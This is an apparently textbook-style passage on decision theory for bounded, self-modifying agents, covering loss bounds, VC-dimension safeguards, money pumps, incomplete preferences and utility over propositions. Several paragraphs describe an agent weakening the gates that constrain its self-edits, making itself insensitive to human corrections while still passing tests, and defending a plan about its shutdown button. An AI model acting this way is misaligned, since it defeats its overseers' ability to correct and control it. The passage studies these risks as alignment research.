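Only the ε-optimizer's losses can grow through self-modification. Suppose that by step $t$ the agent has turned into a successor that will lose δ from then on, compared with what the original policy would have obtained. Seen from step 1, discounting shrinks this loss to $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$. The original agent may accept any plan that falls short of the best one by no more than ε, so $\delta$ can be as large as $\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$. Since no agent can lose more than the maximum total utility, the bound on the expected loss is

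$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

For example, take an agent that could earn a utility of 1 at every step, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. The best total is 10, so the agent tolerates errors of 1%. It could behave perfectly for 44 steps and then, from step 45, become an agent that earns nothing. This plan loses $0.9^{44} \times 10$, or about 0.097, which is within its tolerance. With γ = 0.99 and errors that are again 1% of the maximum, the bound allows total loss after about 460 steps. Tětek and colleagues prove that some agents come within a factor of γ of the bound, so the bound cannot be improved much.

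The bound is an average over what the agent might observe, so in an unlikely case the collapse can happen immediately. The same agent might plan to become worthless after the first step if it observes something with a 1% probability, because this lowers its expected utility by only 0.01 × 9 = 0.09.

An agent that cannot modify itself is safer only if its errors stay within ε every time it acts. Its loss from step 45 onwards is then at most 0.1, the same limit as at step 1, because the same program is still making the choices. In a self-modifying agent, a different program makes those choices, and the agent only had to approve that program at an earlier step.

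None of this is a serious loss by the original agent's own standards, since it cares very little about step 45. Tětek and colleagues are concerned with cases where the designers care about the long run and added discounting only to make the calculations manageable.

The other three imperfections are errors of knowledge, and the limit on the loss they cause is the same at step 1,000 as at step 1. A misaligned agent can lose up to $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is 0.2 out of 10 when ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9. The factor of 2 is there because the agent may overrate one option by the full error and underrate another by as much. An ignorant agent with an error of the same size can lose up to about 1.65. An agent with any of these errors still maximises perfectly, but by a slightly wrong standard. The theorem for realistic agents applies to it with that standard in place of the correct one, so all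 its successors pursue the same slightly wrong goal. If it also makes imperfect choices, its losses can grow over time.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every ε-optimizer will deteriorate so badly. Large errors may be rarer than small ones, and human operators may step in, which the model does not allow. An agent that knew it was fallible might be more reluctant to modify itself, though it could make the same errors in reasoning about this. Even so, the result shows that what holds for perfect agents need not hold for nearly perfect ones. Omohundro's conclusion is a theorem about an ideal maximiser that judges realistically. For a bounded agent it is at most a tendency, whose strength depends on the kind of mistakes the agent makes.

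### Losing the ability to learn

Tětek and colleagues assumed that the ignorant agent's error stays within a fixed limit. An agent that rewrites the part of itself that learns might exceed any such limit, and could then pursue its old goal with worse and worse information. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* when self-modification preserves the ability to learn from examples.

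Their answer uses the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a family of rules is. It is the largest number of points that the family can sort into two classes in every possible way. If a learner sorts points on a line by whether a polynomial of degree up to $d$ is positive or negative there, the VC dimension is $d + 1$. A learner that has 20 examples and has raised its degree to 19 can fit them perfectly even if coin tosses decided the labels, so it can't use that fit to judge how well it will predict the next point. Each increase in degree may have looked like an improvement, because the fit never got worse.

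Wang and colleagues consider every rule that the agent could come to use through modifications it would accept. They prove that the agent keeps a general guarantee of learning if and only if this collection of rules has a finite VC dimension. Keeping each stage of the agent simple isn't enough, because an agent that considers only one rule at each stage, but a new one every time, might work through a collection with infinite VC dimension.

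The proof applies a classic result to the collection of rules. If the collection's VC dimension is at most $K$, then with probability $1 - \delta$ the error rate of *every* rule on $m$ random examples is within $\sqrt{(K + \log(1/\delta))/m}$ of its true error rate, up to a constant factor. So with enough examples, a rule that makes few errors on them probably has a low true error rate. If the VC dimension is infinite, then for any number of examples there is a larger set of points that the rules can label in every possible way. The labels the learner has seen then don't constrain the labels of the other points, so no number of examples is enough for every case.

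Wang and colleagues also prove that an agent can cross this line through edits that each increase its utility. But the proof comes close to assuming this result, because it requires that the utility function directly reward flexibility and that the agent can always find an edit that adds flexibility without making the fit worse. An agent can also harm itself by cutting its memory down to a fixed number of states. It can then no longer reliably learn where a threshold among the whole numbers lies, even though threshold rules have a VC dimension of only 1.

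To stay on the safe side, they propose a *two-gate* rule, under which an agent accepts an edit only if it passes both of these tests:

- **Validation.** The edit must lower the error rate on a separate set of examples by at least $2\varepsilon_V + \tau$. Here $\varepsilon_V$ is the margin within which measured error rates can be trusted, and τ is the improvement required.
- **Capacity.** The new rules must belong to a family of limited VC dimension that was fixed before anyone looked at the validation examples.

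Suppose measured error rates are accurate to within 3 percentage points and the required improvement is 1 point. An edit then has to lower the measured rate by at least 7 points, say from 30% to 23%. The true rate was at least 27% before the edit and is at most 26% after it, so it fell by at least 1 point. If the true rate starts at 30% and the best rule in the family has a rate of 10%, the agent can therefore accept at most 20 edits.

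The guarantee assumes the examples are independent draws from a source that never changes, which is rarely true for an agent whose actions affect what it sees. Learning can also succeed without the guarantee. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often learn far better than such worst-case results suggest.

A harder problem is that the agent may be able to rewrite the gates. If the gates block an edit that would increase the agent's utility, the agent has a reason to weaken them. Wang and colleagues say that either something outside the agent must enforce the gates or any change to them must preserve the same limit on capacity. They do not claim to have solved the problem of how to protect whatever enforces the gates.

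In a later position paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, the same group (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) argues that a self-modifying AI system should remain *teachable*, meaning that corrections from people can still change its general behaviour. If corrections hinder a system's goals, it might make itself less sensitive to them, or treat each one as an isolated exception, and still pass every test of its present behaviour.

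Wang and colleagues illustrate this with what they call a toy experiment on artificial data, in which one learner stopped training at a fixed budget and another trained for more than twice as long. Their accuracy on new data was almost the same, at 91.7% and 91.5%. The gap between test loss and training loss was 0.030 for the first learner and 0.058 for the second. The same correction then raised their accuracy on related cases by 0.50 and 0.44 percentage points. The reported spreads are larger than the differences between the learners, at 0.034 and 0.037 for the gaps and 0.39 and 0.33 points for the gains. The learners also differed only in how long they trained, and neither modified itself, so the experiment gives little evidence about what a self-modifying system would do.

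## Whether a bounded agent needs a utility function

The theorem about realistic agents assumes the agent already has a utility function. Omohundro also argued that capable agents would come to have one. In a 2007 paper, he claimed that an agent that doesn't act like an expected utility maximiser has vulnerabilities that others can exploit. If so, an agent that can rewrite its own preferences has a reason to repair them until a utility function can represent them.

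The simplest vulnerability is a cycle of preferences. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay a cent for each trade it likes. A trader can lead it round the cycle until it has its original drink back and is three cents poorer. This is a *money pump*, and it works because the agent strictly prefers what it gets in each trade to what it gives up. An agent that merely can't compare some of its options is harder to exploit.

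### Indifference and gaps

The Ordering axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern includes *completeness*, which requires that an agent either prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, points out that an agent can also have a *preferential gap*, in which it lacks a preference without being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will prefer whichever pot we add a bill to. But someone with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may still have no preference when we add a dollar to the egg.

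No utility function can represent her preferences. It would have to assign the egg and the egg with a dollar the same number as the album, yet she prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone. A bounded agent may also have gaps in its preferences because it hasn't finished comparing its options. More thought might close those gaps, though it might not settle her choice between the egg and the album.

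### The standard pump

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for incomplete preferences in 1997. Let A be the egg, A− the egg minus a dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A− and has a gap between B and each of them.

1. The agent holds A, and a trader offers B in exchange. It has no preference, so it may accept.
2. It now holds B, and the trader offers A−. Again it has no preference, so it may accept.
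3. It ends up with A−, although it could have kept A and knew about both offers from the start.

The agent has followed a *dominated* strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect it cares about and better in none. But it could have refused either trade without acting against its preferences. Thornley therefore calls the pump *non-forcing*, and proposes that the agent avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has given up A for B refuses A−.

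He argues that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its later choices. Suppose the agent turned down A and must now choose between B and C. If B is worse than A, the policy tells it to take C. That would go against its preferences only if C were worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and an agent that predicted this would not have turned down A.

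One might object that A is no longer available at the second trade and so should not affect the choice. This objection is weaker than the similar one against paying Omega, because the agent loses nothing by its own standards when it refuses A−, while paying Omega means giving up money it would rather keep.

### What the theorems say

Thornley's larger claim is that no theorem implies that agents who can't be represented as expected utility maximisers are liable to follow dominated strategies. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Jeffrey and Bolker show which preferences a utility function can represent, but do not involve exploitation. Dutch book arguments do involve it, but they constrain credences rather than preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution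 that gives every circumstance a positive probability. But the theorem assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

Money-pump arguments might still support the conclusion, but they need further assumptions about how the agent chooses. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson uses them to defend all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms as requirements of rationality. According to Thornley, Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences. Thornley asks what advanced artificial agents will do, which may differ from what rationality requires. Adam Bales asks the same question in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023) and also finds the argument from exploitation unsuccessful.

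### Petersen's choice rule

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, gives a general rule, which he calls *Dynamic Strong Maximality*. It uses a test for a set of plans. The agent strikes out every plan that it likes less than another, and then every plan that it considers exactly as good as one already struck out. It may follow a plan if:

- the plan survives this test among the plans still available, and
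- no other surviving plan was more choiceworthy at an earlier stage.

In the standard money pump, the agent starts with three plans: keep A, trade it for B and stop, or trade for B and then go on to A−. It rules out the third because it prefers A to A−. Once it has traded for B, it can stop or go on to A−, and it prefers neither to the other. It stops because only that plan was acceptable at the start.

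Suppose the second offer is A+, slightly better than A. Keeping A at the start fails the test, so the agent has to trade it for B, even though it has no preference between A and B. It may then stop at B or go on to A+.

Petersen proves that if the agent knows all the choices ahead, a plan is acceptable later exactly when it was acceptable at the start. The agent therefore never ends up with something worse than it could have had. A version of the rule that works backwards from the last choice extends this result to uncertain events, even when their probabilities depend on what the agent will do afterwards. The proofs require only that no cycle of "at least as good as" contains a strict preference, which is weaker than full transitivity.

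Incomplete preferences therefore don't by themselves make an agent exploitable. However, following the rule can require a lot of planning. An agent that can accept or refuse each of ten successive offers has 1,024 possible sequences of choices, not counting the possible outcomes of chance events.

### Binding oneself to a complete ranking

John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that an agent with incomplete preferences will want to complete them. Wentworth had earlier defended such preferences as harmless, until Nate Soares of MIRI persuaded him otherwise. The argument treats the agent as a committee that accepts a trade only if every member prefers it. In the example, John and David share a pizza, with these utilities:

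| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any trade from anchovy to pepperoni, so their committee can't get from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell suggest a contract in which each gives up a veto, perhaps only with some probability.

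To see why the probabilities matter, suppose the committee starts with mushroom or anchovy, each with probability 1/2. It then gets one offer, which is pepperoni with probability 3/4 and anchovy with probability 1/4. The possible contracts include:

| Contract | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | John's average | David's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1.875 | 2.375 |
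| Both give up their vetoes | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| John gives up his; David gives up his with probability 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 2.5 |

If both simply give up their vetoes, David does worse than before. In the randomised contract, the chance of anchovy stays the same and a probability of 1/8 moves from mushroom to pepperoni, so both gain.

Wentworth and Lorell claim that a similar contract helps whenever an agent prefers B to A and has a gap between C and each of them. If no three options fit this pattern, gaps work like indifference. The options then fall into groups, and the agent prefers everything in one group to everything in the next. Numbering the groups gives a utility function, but the numbers only rank outcomes. Showing that the agent judges gambles by expected utility would also require the Independence and Archimedean axioms.

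### What the contract assumes

The argument requires good estimates of future offers. If the chance of a pepperoni offer is 95% instead of 75%, the randomised contract lowers David's average from about 2.48 to 2.37. The members must also agree on these estimates, and every trade the contract relies on must have some chance of occurring. The gain from the contract must exceed any loss from making and enforcing it.

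Another problem, which Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge, is that the committee plans ahead when it signs the contract but considers only the next pizza when it trades. This could describe a short-sighted agent whose preferences were shaped for long-term results by a designer or by evolution, but it is an odd description of an agent that modifies itself.

In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley turned this into a dilemma. If the agent foresees that anchovy will lead to pepperoni, it can make both trades without completing its preferences. If it doesn't foresee this, it won't know what it missed and has no reason to change. He also described a case where commitment doesn't reduce the chance of a dominated choice. The agent chooses between A and B. There is a 50% chance that choosing B would lead to an offer of A+, and a 50% chance that choosing A would lead to an offer of B+ instead.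 If the agent chooses A with probability $p$, it misses the improvement with probability $0.5p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5$, whatever the value of $p$.

If the A+ case has a probability of 60%, always choosing B lowers that probability to 40%. But always choosing B also rules out B+, so it doesn't simply replace worse outcomes with better ones.

Wentworth replied that an agent can think ahead without knowing which trades it will get. This describes most bounded agents well, and it weakens the dilemma. In the pizza example, an agent that compares whole plans will reject keeping both vetoes even if its preferences are incomplete, because the randomised contract is better for both members. It has no preference between the randomised contract and giving up both vetoes, because John does better under one and David under the other.

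### Whether choosing a plan completes the preferences

Wentworth objects that Petersen's rule completes the agent's preferences all at once, when it chooses a plan. The pizza example partly supports him. Giving up both vetoes is the best plan for someone who weighs the two members' utilities equally. The randomised contract is among the best plans for someone who gives David's utility twice the weight of John's. Once the agent has chosen either plan, an observer could predict its trades using a single utility function.

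Petersen replies that this confuses what an agent happens to choose with what it must choose. If a mule can't compare hay with water, we can predict where it will end up once it starts walking, but it could have walked the other way. Suppose an agent is offered A, B and A+, an improved version of A, and sometimes takes A+ and sometimes B. A complete ranking would have to treat A+ and B as equally good. If we then replace A with B+, an improved version of B, the ranking implies that the agent will never take A+, because B+ is better than B and therefore better than A+. An agent that can't compare A+ with either B or B+ might still take A+.

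The disagreement matters to AI researchers because Thornley hopes to use gaps to keep AI systems under control. A system with no preference between being shut down earlier and later would have no reason to spend resources influencing the shutdown button. Wentworth fears such a system would settle on a plan in which someone presses the button, or one in which nobody does, and then defend that plan. Petersen agrees his rule alone wouldn't prevent this, and says Thornley's proposal contains further requirements. Another reader of Petersen's post raised a related worry using the A+ case, because the agent in that case crosses a gap to reach something better.

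Petersen also considers agents that have not imagined some of the choices ahead of them. If these choices bring no new outcomes, the agent can still choose either of two outcomes it cannot compare. New outcomes can force its choice between some of these pairs, but not all of them. For example, if outcomes come in three kinds and the agent can compare only outcomes of the same kind, it can always choose any of the three kinds' best outcomes. These proofs assume that there are no chance events and that both preference and comparability are transitive.

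### Gambles without a complete ranking

An agent without a single utility function may still have a set of utility functions. Nau shows in *The shape of incomplete preferences* that if an agent's preferences satisfy a standard list of axioms apart from completeness, a set of expected utilities can represent them. The agent prefers one option to another when every member of the set ranks it higher.

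Risk makes incomplete preferences harder to manage. Suppose a coin toss determines which of two boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and a dollar is then added to the left-hand box. The owner doesn't know how the coin landed. The left-hand box gives her the same chances of the two prizes plus a dollar, so Stochastic Dominance requires her to prefer it. But however the coin landed, she doesn't prefer the contents of the left-hand box to those of the right-hand one, so Statewise Maximality permits her to have no preference between the boxes. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue for preferring the left-hand box. Representing her preferences with any set of utility functions that value the dollar gives the same result.

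Sets of utility functions have an odd consequence. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to give John a utility of 3 and David 0, or John 0 and David 3, while the alternative gives each of them 1 for certain. The gamble averages 1.5 for each member, so the committee prefers it, although it doesn't prefer either possible outcome to the certain one. This violates Negative Dominance, the principle that a gamble can be better only if at least one of its outcomes is better than some outcome of the alternative. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that Negative Dominance and Independence conflict whenever preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options. An expected utility maximiser satisfies both automatically. An agent with such incomplete preferences must violate at least one, though this doesn't by itself expose it to a money pump.

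### The price of an inconsistency

Even when an agent's preferences really are inconsistent, an exploiter has to find the inconsistency, and the possible loss may be small. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) measures this loss by the *total money pump*, the most a trader could extract from a consumer given a record of her purchases. Suppose she buys tea for 3 dollars on Monday, when coffee costs 1, and coffee for 3 on Tuesday, when tea costs 1. A trader who starts with tea could sell it to her on Monday for 3 and buy coffee for 1. On Tuesday he could sell her the coffee for 3 and buy tea for 1. He makes 4 dollars and has the same stock as before.

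In general, let $p_t$ be the prices on day $t$ and $x_t$ what she bought. A trading strategy σ matches each day's purchase with the purchase from some day, using each purchase once. The trader's profit is what he receives for the goods he sells her, minus what he pays for the goods he buys from her:

$$\text{profit}(\sigma) = \sum_t p_t \cdot x_t \;-\; \sum_t p_t \cdot x_{\sigma(t)}$$

Twenty purchases can be matched in about 2.4 quintillion ways, but standard algorithms find the best matching in a number of steps that grows roughly with the cube of the number of purchases. This kind of inconsistency is therefore much easier to find than incoherence in a list of credences. But to make money from it, the trader needs to predict her purchases, while the measure uses her past purchases.

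Removing an inconsistency or filling a gap also takes time and effort. If comparing the egg with the album would take the egg's owner an afternoon worth 100 dollars, and traders would otherwise take a dollar from her ten times, she should leave the gap alone. If they would do so every day for years, she should fill it or adopt a safer rule. Thorstad holds that we should judge methods of forming beliefs by how well they perform across the environment where people use them. Similarly, a way of choosing that would be ruinous on a stock exchange may be sensible at home.

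The available rules differ in how much they demand. Suppose again that the agent starts with A and can trade it for B, and then B for either A− or A+:

| Rule | Possible results if A− follows B | Possible results if A+ follows B | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any trade that isn't for something worse | A, B or A− | A, B or A+ | A comparison with what it holds |
| Accept only strict improvements | A | A | A comparison with what it holds |
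| Refuse anything worse than an option turned down | A or B | A, B or A+ | Memory of past options |
| Petersen's rule | A or B | B or A+ | Knowledge of the choices ahead |

An agent that accepts only strict improvements avoids the loss without needing memory or foresight, but it sometimes misses A+. This may be a good tradeoff for an agent with very little computing power.

Limited resources can also favour a utility function. Once an agent has a number for every option, it can compare any two in one step, without remembering past options or consulting a set of utility functions. This reason for completing its preferences does not depend on the risk of exploitation. But the agent has to find the numbers first, and if it assigns them hastily, it may commit itself to exchanges it would reject after more thought.

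### A bounded standard for preferences

Logical induction suggests a way to define coherence for a bounded agent's preferences. We could require that no trader with comparable computing power can extract unlimited value from the agent while risking only a limited amount. An agent that met this requirement could still have gaps in its preferences and lose an occasional dollar, but it could not keep paying to trade around the tea, coffee and cocoa cycle forever.

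No theorem shows that an agent with incomplete preferences can meet this standard, or that meeting it requires a utility function. Petersen's agents can have gaps in their preferences, but his guarantees against loss don't account for the resources that planning uses. Logical inductors face traders with limited computing power, but the theorems about them concern only beliefs. The inductive agents of Oesterheld and colleagues learn to choose with limited resources, but each option they take yields a numerical reward, so the theory assumes a complete ranking.

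Some defenders of coherence arguments also think the general theorem is unfinished. A contributor to *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?* (2024) proposes starting from the ability to push the world into a small set of states, which they call a likely piece of a future coherence theorem. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) argues that even a proof that useful agents must maximise utility would tell us little about their behaviour, because a robot that only twitches also maximises some utility function.

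## What a utility function can be about

The walker with the umbrella assigned utilities to outcomes such as "dry but encumbered", which leave out almost everything about the world. Such outcomes are enough for a single decision, but a theory that covers all of an agent's preferences needs a more general account of what utilities are assigned to. The usual answer is complete possible worlds. This causes problems for an agent that is only a small part of its world, even if its preferences have no gaps.

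### Reductive utility

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, gives the name *reductive utility* to a view that he thinks many people partly hold without spelling it out. It makes three claims:

- **Worlds are physical.** An agent's beliefs are about which complete physical configuration of the universe is the real one.
- **Utility depends only on the world.** A complete description of a world, written ω, settles its utility, $U(\omega)$.
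- **Utility is computable.** Some program can calculate $U(\omega)$ to any accuracy.

The third claim seems natural because an agent that runs on a computer has to use its utility function somehow. The second claim makes that function complicated. If ω lists only the positions of quarks and the agent cares about beauty, the function has to include a procedure for finding beauty in an arrangement of quarks.

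Emmy, the embedded agent, is smaller than her world, so she could not store a complete description of it. She also starts out ignorant of physics, so she would not know how to write one. And if ω is infinitely long, she could never finish reading it.

One reader of the post objected that people pursue goals they can't evaluate. For example, a general trying to win a war chooses actions that seem to improve his chances, without working out the probability of victory from everything he knows. Demski answered that programs such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, also rely on rough estimates of positions, but they learn those estimates from finished games, which they can score. Emmy never has a finished world to score and so can't learn estimates this way.

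### Why a computable utility function is continuous

The third claim also rules out some preferences that are easy to state. Here ω is an infinite string of 0s and 1s, each answering one yes-or-no question about the world. The utility function U is computable if some program F, given ω and any margin ε > 0, prints a number within ε of $U(\omega)$ and halts.

1. Since F halts, it reads only finitely many digits of ω. Suppose it reads none beyond the first $k$.
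2. Let ω′ be any other world with the same first $k$ digits. F cannot tell the two apart, so it prints the same number for both.
3. That number is within ε of both utilities, so they differ by at most 2ε.

Worlds that agree for long enough must therefore have nearly equal utilities, which is what it means for the function to be *continuous*.

Suppose digit $t$ records whether the agent pressed a certain button on day $t$, and the utility is $2^{-t}$ if the first press comes on day $t$ and 0 if the agent never presses it. This utility function is computable. For example, a program that has to compute the utility to within 0.001 can stop reading after ten days, because a first press after that is worth less than 0.0005.

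In Demski's example, utility is 10 if the agent presses the button on any day and −10 if it never does. No program can calculate this utility to within 1. Given the string of all 0s, where the button is never pressed, such a program would have to print a number between −11 and −9 and halt after reading finitely many digits, say 1,000. It would then print the same number for the world where the first press comes on day 1,001, which has a utility of 10.

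For strings of 0s and 1s, a standard argument from topology gives a stronger result, that for each margin a single $k$ works for every world. If the digits record successive days, an agent with a computable utility function must therefore treat everything after some fixed day as almost irrelevant. In an online discussion, one participant asked whether there is any date at which a wonderful civilisation could die out and its history still be almost as good as if it had lasted forever. Anyone who answers no has a preference that reductive utility rules out.

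Two proposed changes to how the example describes worlds run into problems. Another reader suggested using just two worlds, one where the agent eventually presses the button and one where it never does, which makes the utility trivial to compute. But the agent observes only whether it has pressed the button so far, so its worlds have to include the daily record as well. Demski considered adding a digit at the front that is 1 if a press ever comes, so that the program needs to read only that digit. But a 1 followed by endless 0s then describes no possible world, and no program can detect such a string by reading finitely many digits.

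### The procrastination paradox

Demski took the button from a problem about whether agents can trust their later selves to act. In the original version, the agent acts on proofs and wants someone to press the button eventually. If it can prove on a given day that someone will press the button later, it doesn't press it that day. Each day's agent also trusts the next day's agent, meaning that its theory proves that whatever the next agent's theory proves is true.

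1. Today's agent knows that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or leave it alone. If it leaves the button alone, it will have proved that a press comes later still.
2. Today's agent trusts that proof.
3. Either way, a press will come after today, so today's agent leaves the button alone.
4. Every later agent reasons in the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

Every agent in the sequence has proved something false. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) presents the general theorem, which Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved. If an infinite series of theories all extend Peano arithmetic, and each proves that the next is sound, then all of them have only *nonstandard models*. Any structure in which all their theorems hold must contain extra "numbers" that are larger than 0, 1, 2 and every other ordinary number. The theory is consistent,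 and in such a structure someone does press the button on some day N, but N is one of the extra numbers, so that day never arrives.

The Löbian obstacle is the opposite problem, in which an agent cannot trust a successor that uses the same theory as the agent. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows that both problems can arise in one model based on formal logic. In that model, simple designs either let an agent put off an important task forever or prevent it from approving obviously safe rewrites.

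An agent with Demski's preferences faces a similar temptation even if it never proves anything. On any given day it loses nothing by waiting until tomorrow, but if it always waits, it gets −10. A defender of reductive utility might consider the view better for forbidding these preferences. It also forbids those behind other puzzles, such as the St Petersburg paradox, in which a gamble with ever larger prizes has infinite expected utility. Demski would prefer a theory that permits such preferences and explains how an agent should act on them.

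### The Jeffrey-Bolker framework

He finds one in the version of expected utility theory that Richard Jeffrey devised and Ethan Bolker axiomatised. In it, probability and utility, which Jeffrey calls desirability, both attach to propositions, and a proposition can be as unspecific as "I go for a swim". Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, illustrates this with an example from Savage, who had treated a refreshing swim with friends as a final outcome. But the swimmer might get cramp and might then drown, so how much she wants to swim depends on how likely she thinks these things are.

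If A and B cannot both be true, the desirability of "A or B" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities:

$$U(A \lor B) = \frac{P(A)\,U(A) + P(B)\,U(B)}{P(A) + P(B)}$$

Suppose staying on the beach is worth 0 to her, a swim without cramp is worth 10, cramp she survives is worth 0, and drowning is worth −10,000. If she thinks 1% of swimmers with cramp drown, then swimming and getting cramp is worth −100. If she also thinks she has a 5% chance of cramp, the swim is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. If the chance of cramp rises to 10%, the swim is worth −1, and she should stay on the beach.

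She could go on dividing. A swim without cramp might be in warm or cold water, and the cold water might be clean or dirty. Bolker's axioms assume that every proposition except the contradictory one can be split like this, so there is no most specific proposition to serve as a complete world. Demski concludes that a theory of preference need not mention worlds. The agent has to be able to evaluate the propositions it thinks about and keep those evaluations consistent with one another.

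This consistency includes a property that Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, calls *partition invariance*. The desirability of the swim must be the same however the swimmer divides it into possible cases. If warm and cold water are equally likely and a swim in warm water is worth 7, a swim in cold water must be worth 2, since the average must still be 4.5. Savage's formula is guaranteed to be right only when the outcomes specify everything the agent cares about. Joyce argues that real decisions never meet this condition, so any acceptable theory needs partition invariance.

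Bolker's representation theorem starts from preferences among propositions and derives the numbers. The preferences must be complete and transitive, so the framework does not allow gaps. They must also be continuous, in a technical sense that differs from the one above, and satisfy two more axioms:

- **Averaging.** If A and B are incompatible and the agent prefers A to B, then "A or B" ranks strictly between them. If A and B are equally good, "A or B" is as good as either.
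- **Impartiality.** Suppose A and B are equally good, C is better or worse, and no two of the three can both be true. If "A or C" is exactly as good as "B or C", the same must hold when we replace C with any other proposition incompatible with A and B.

Impartiality is less obvious than Averaging. We can use C to test whether A and B are equally likely. Suppose A and B are both worth 0, while C is worth 10 and has a probability of 0.2. If A also has a probability of 0.2, "A or C" is worth 5. If B has a probability of 0.3, "B or C" is worth only 4. The agent's preference for "A or C" then shows that she thinks B is likelier than A. The axiom requires all such tests to agree on whether A and B are equally likely. Broome admits that this explanation assumes part of the theory that the axiom is supposed to support, but points out that one of Savage's axioms has the same weakness.

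Averaging is much weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's Independence axiom, because propositions keep their own probabilities when "or" joins them. In Savage's theory, the agent has to rank gambles in which, for example, a coin toss determines tomorrow's weather, whereas Jeffrey's agent never has to imagine the world working differently from how she thinks it does.

The framework does not help with the five-and-ten problem. Averaging implies that no proposition in the ranking has probability zero. If B had probability zero, "A or B" could be exactly as good as A even though B was worse. An agent that is certain it will take the five therefore cannot assign a desirability to taking the ten.

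The framework also measures how good it would be to *learn* that a proposition is true, so it gives the same answer as evidential decision theory on Newcomb's problem. Broome accepts that this may disqualify it as a theory of what to do, but defends it as a theory of value. A prisoner whose twin thinks exactly as she does would be right to welcome the news that she will cooperate. Joyce, a causal decision theorist, takes a similar view. He rejects Jeffrey's rule for choosing acts but argues that every decision theory, including his own, needs Jeffrey's account of rational desire.

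### Why preferences do not settle probabilities

In Savage's theory, an agent's preferences determine a single set of probabilities. In Jeffrey's they usually don't. Choose the scale so that a tautology has a desirability of zero, and let $c$ be any number for which $1 + c\,U(X)$ is positive for every proposition X. Then the following numbers represent exactly the same preferences as $P$ and $U$:

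$$P'(X) = P(X)\,\big(1 + c\,U(X)\big), \qquad U'(X) = \frac{U(X)}{1 + c\,U(X)}$$

The ranking stays the same because $U'$ rises whenever $U$ does.

Suppose a football fan is 50% confident that her team will win, values a win at 1 and a loss at −1, and cares about nothing else. If $c$ is 1/2, the formulas describe her as 75% confident of a win, which she values at 2/3, and as valuing a loss at −2. Both descriptions fit all her preferences among propositions. By choosing $c$ between −1 and 1, we can give her any confidence in a win strictly between 0% and 100%.

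The exception is an agent whose desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, because then only $c = 0$ keeps every probability positive. Joyce thinks the St Petersburg paradox gives us good reason not to have such preferences. Broome notes that Jeffrey's framework at least permits them, because it does not let anyone construct a gamble by assigning arbitrary odds to the prizes.

Joyce concludes that beliefs need their own axioms, applied directly to judgements about which of two propositions is more likely. Villegas proved in 1964 that one such list of axioms determines a unique probability function. Joyce also thinks it would be strange if beliefs depended entirely on preferences, since a Buddhist who has extinguished all desire can still think that some events are unlikely. Separating beliefs from preferences suits a bounded agent, because logical induction provides a standard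 for its beliefs that does not refer to its preferences.

### Value as a revisable estimate

An agent that assigns desirability to propositions can want someone to press the button eventually without inspecting an endless string. It needs only a probability for "I will press the button at some point", which it revises as the days pass. In Demski's illustration, the agent initially assigns a probability of 1/4 to first pressing the button on day 1, 1/8 to day 2, 1/16 to day 3 and so on. These add up to 1/2, and the agent assigns the remaining 1/2 to never pressing it.

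| Days without a press | Probability of ever pressing | Desirability of the agent's situation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |

The agent can compute each row easily, although no program can compute the underlying function on complete worlds. Pressing the button now is worth 10, so the agent would press it at once. Demski uses the example to show how such an agent can update coherently, and does not claim it solves the logical problem behind the original paradox.

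Demski then removes the utility function altogether. The Jeffrey-Bolker axioms still require perfect coherence, which is as hard for a bounded agent to achieve in its values as in its beliefs. He suggests treating value as one more quantity that a logical inductor estimates. The agent estimates how good each proposition is and improves these estimates as it thinks. It may revise them in any way, as long as no efficient trader can exploit them without limit. Nothing in the agent has to correspond to a finished function from worlds to numbers.

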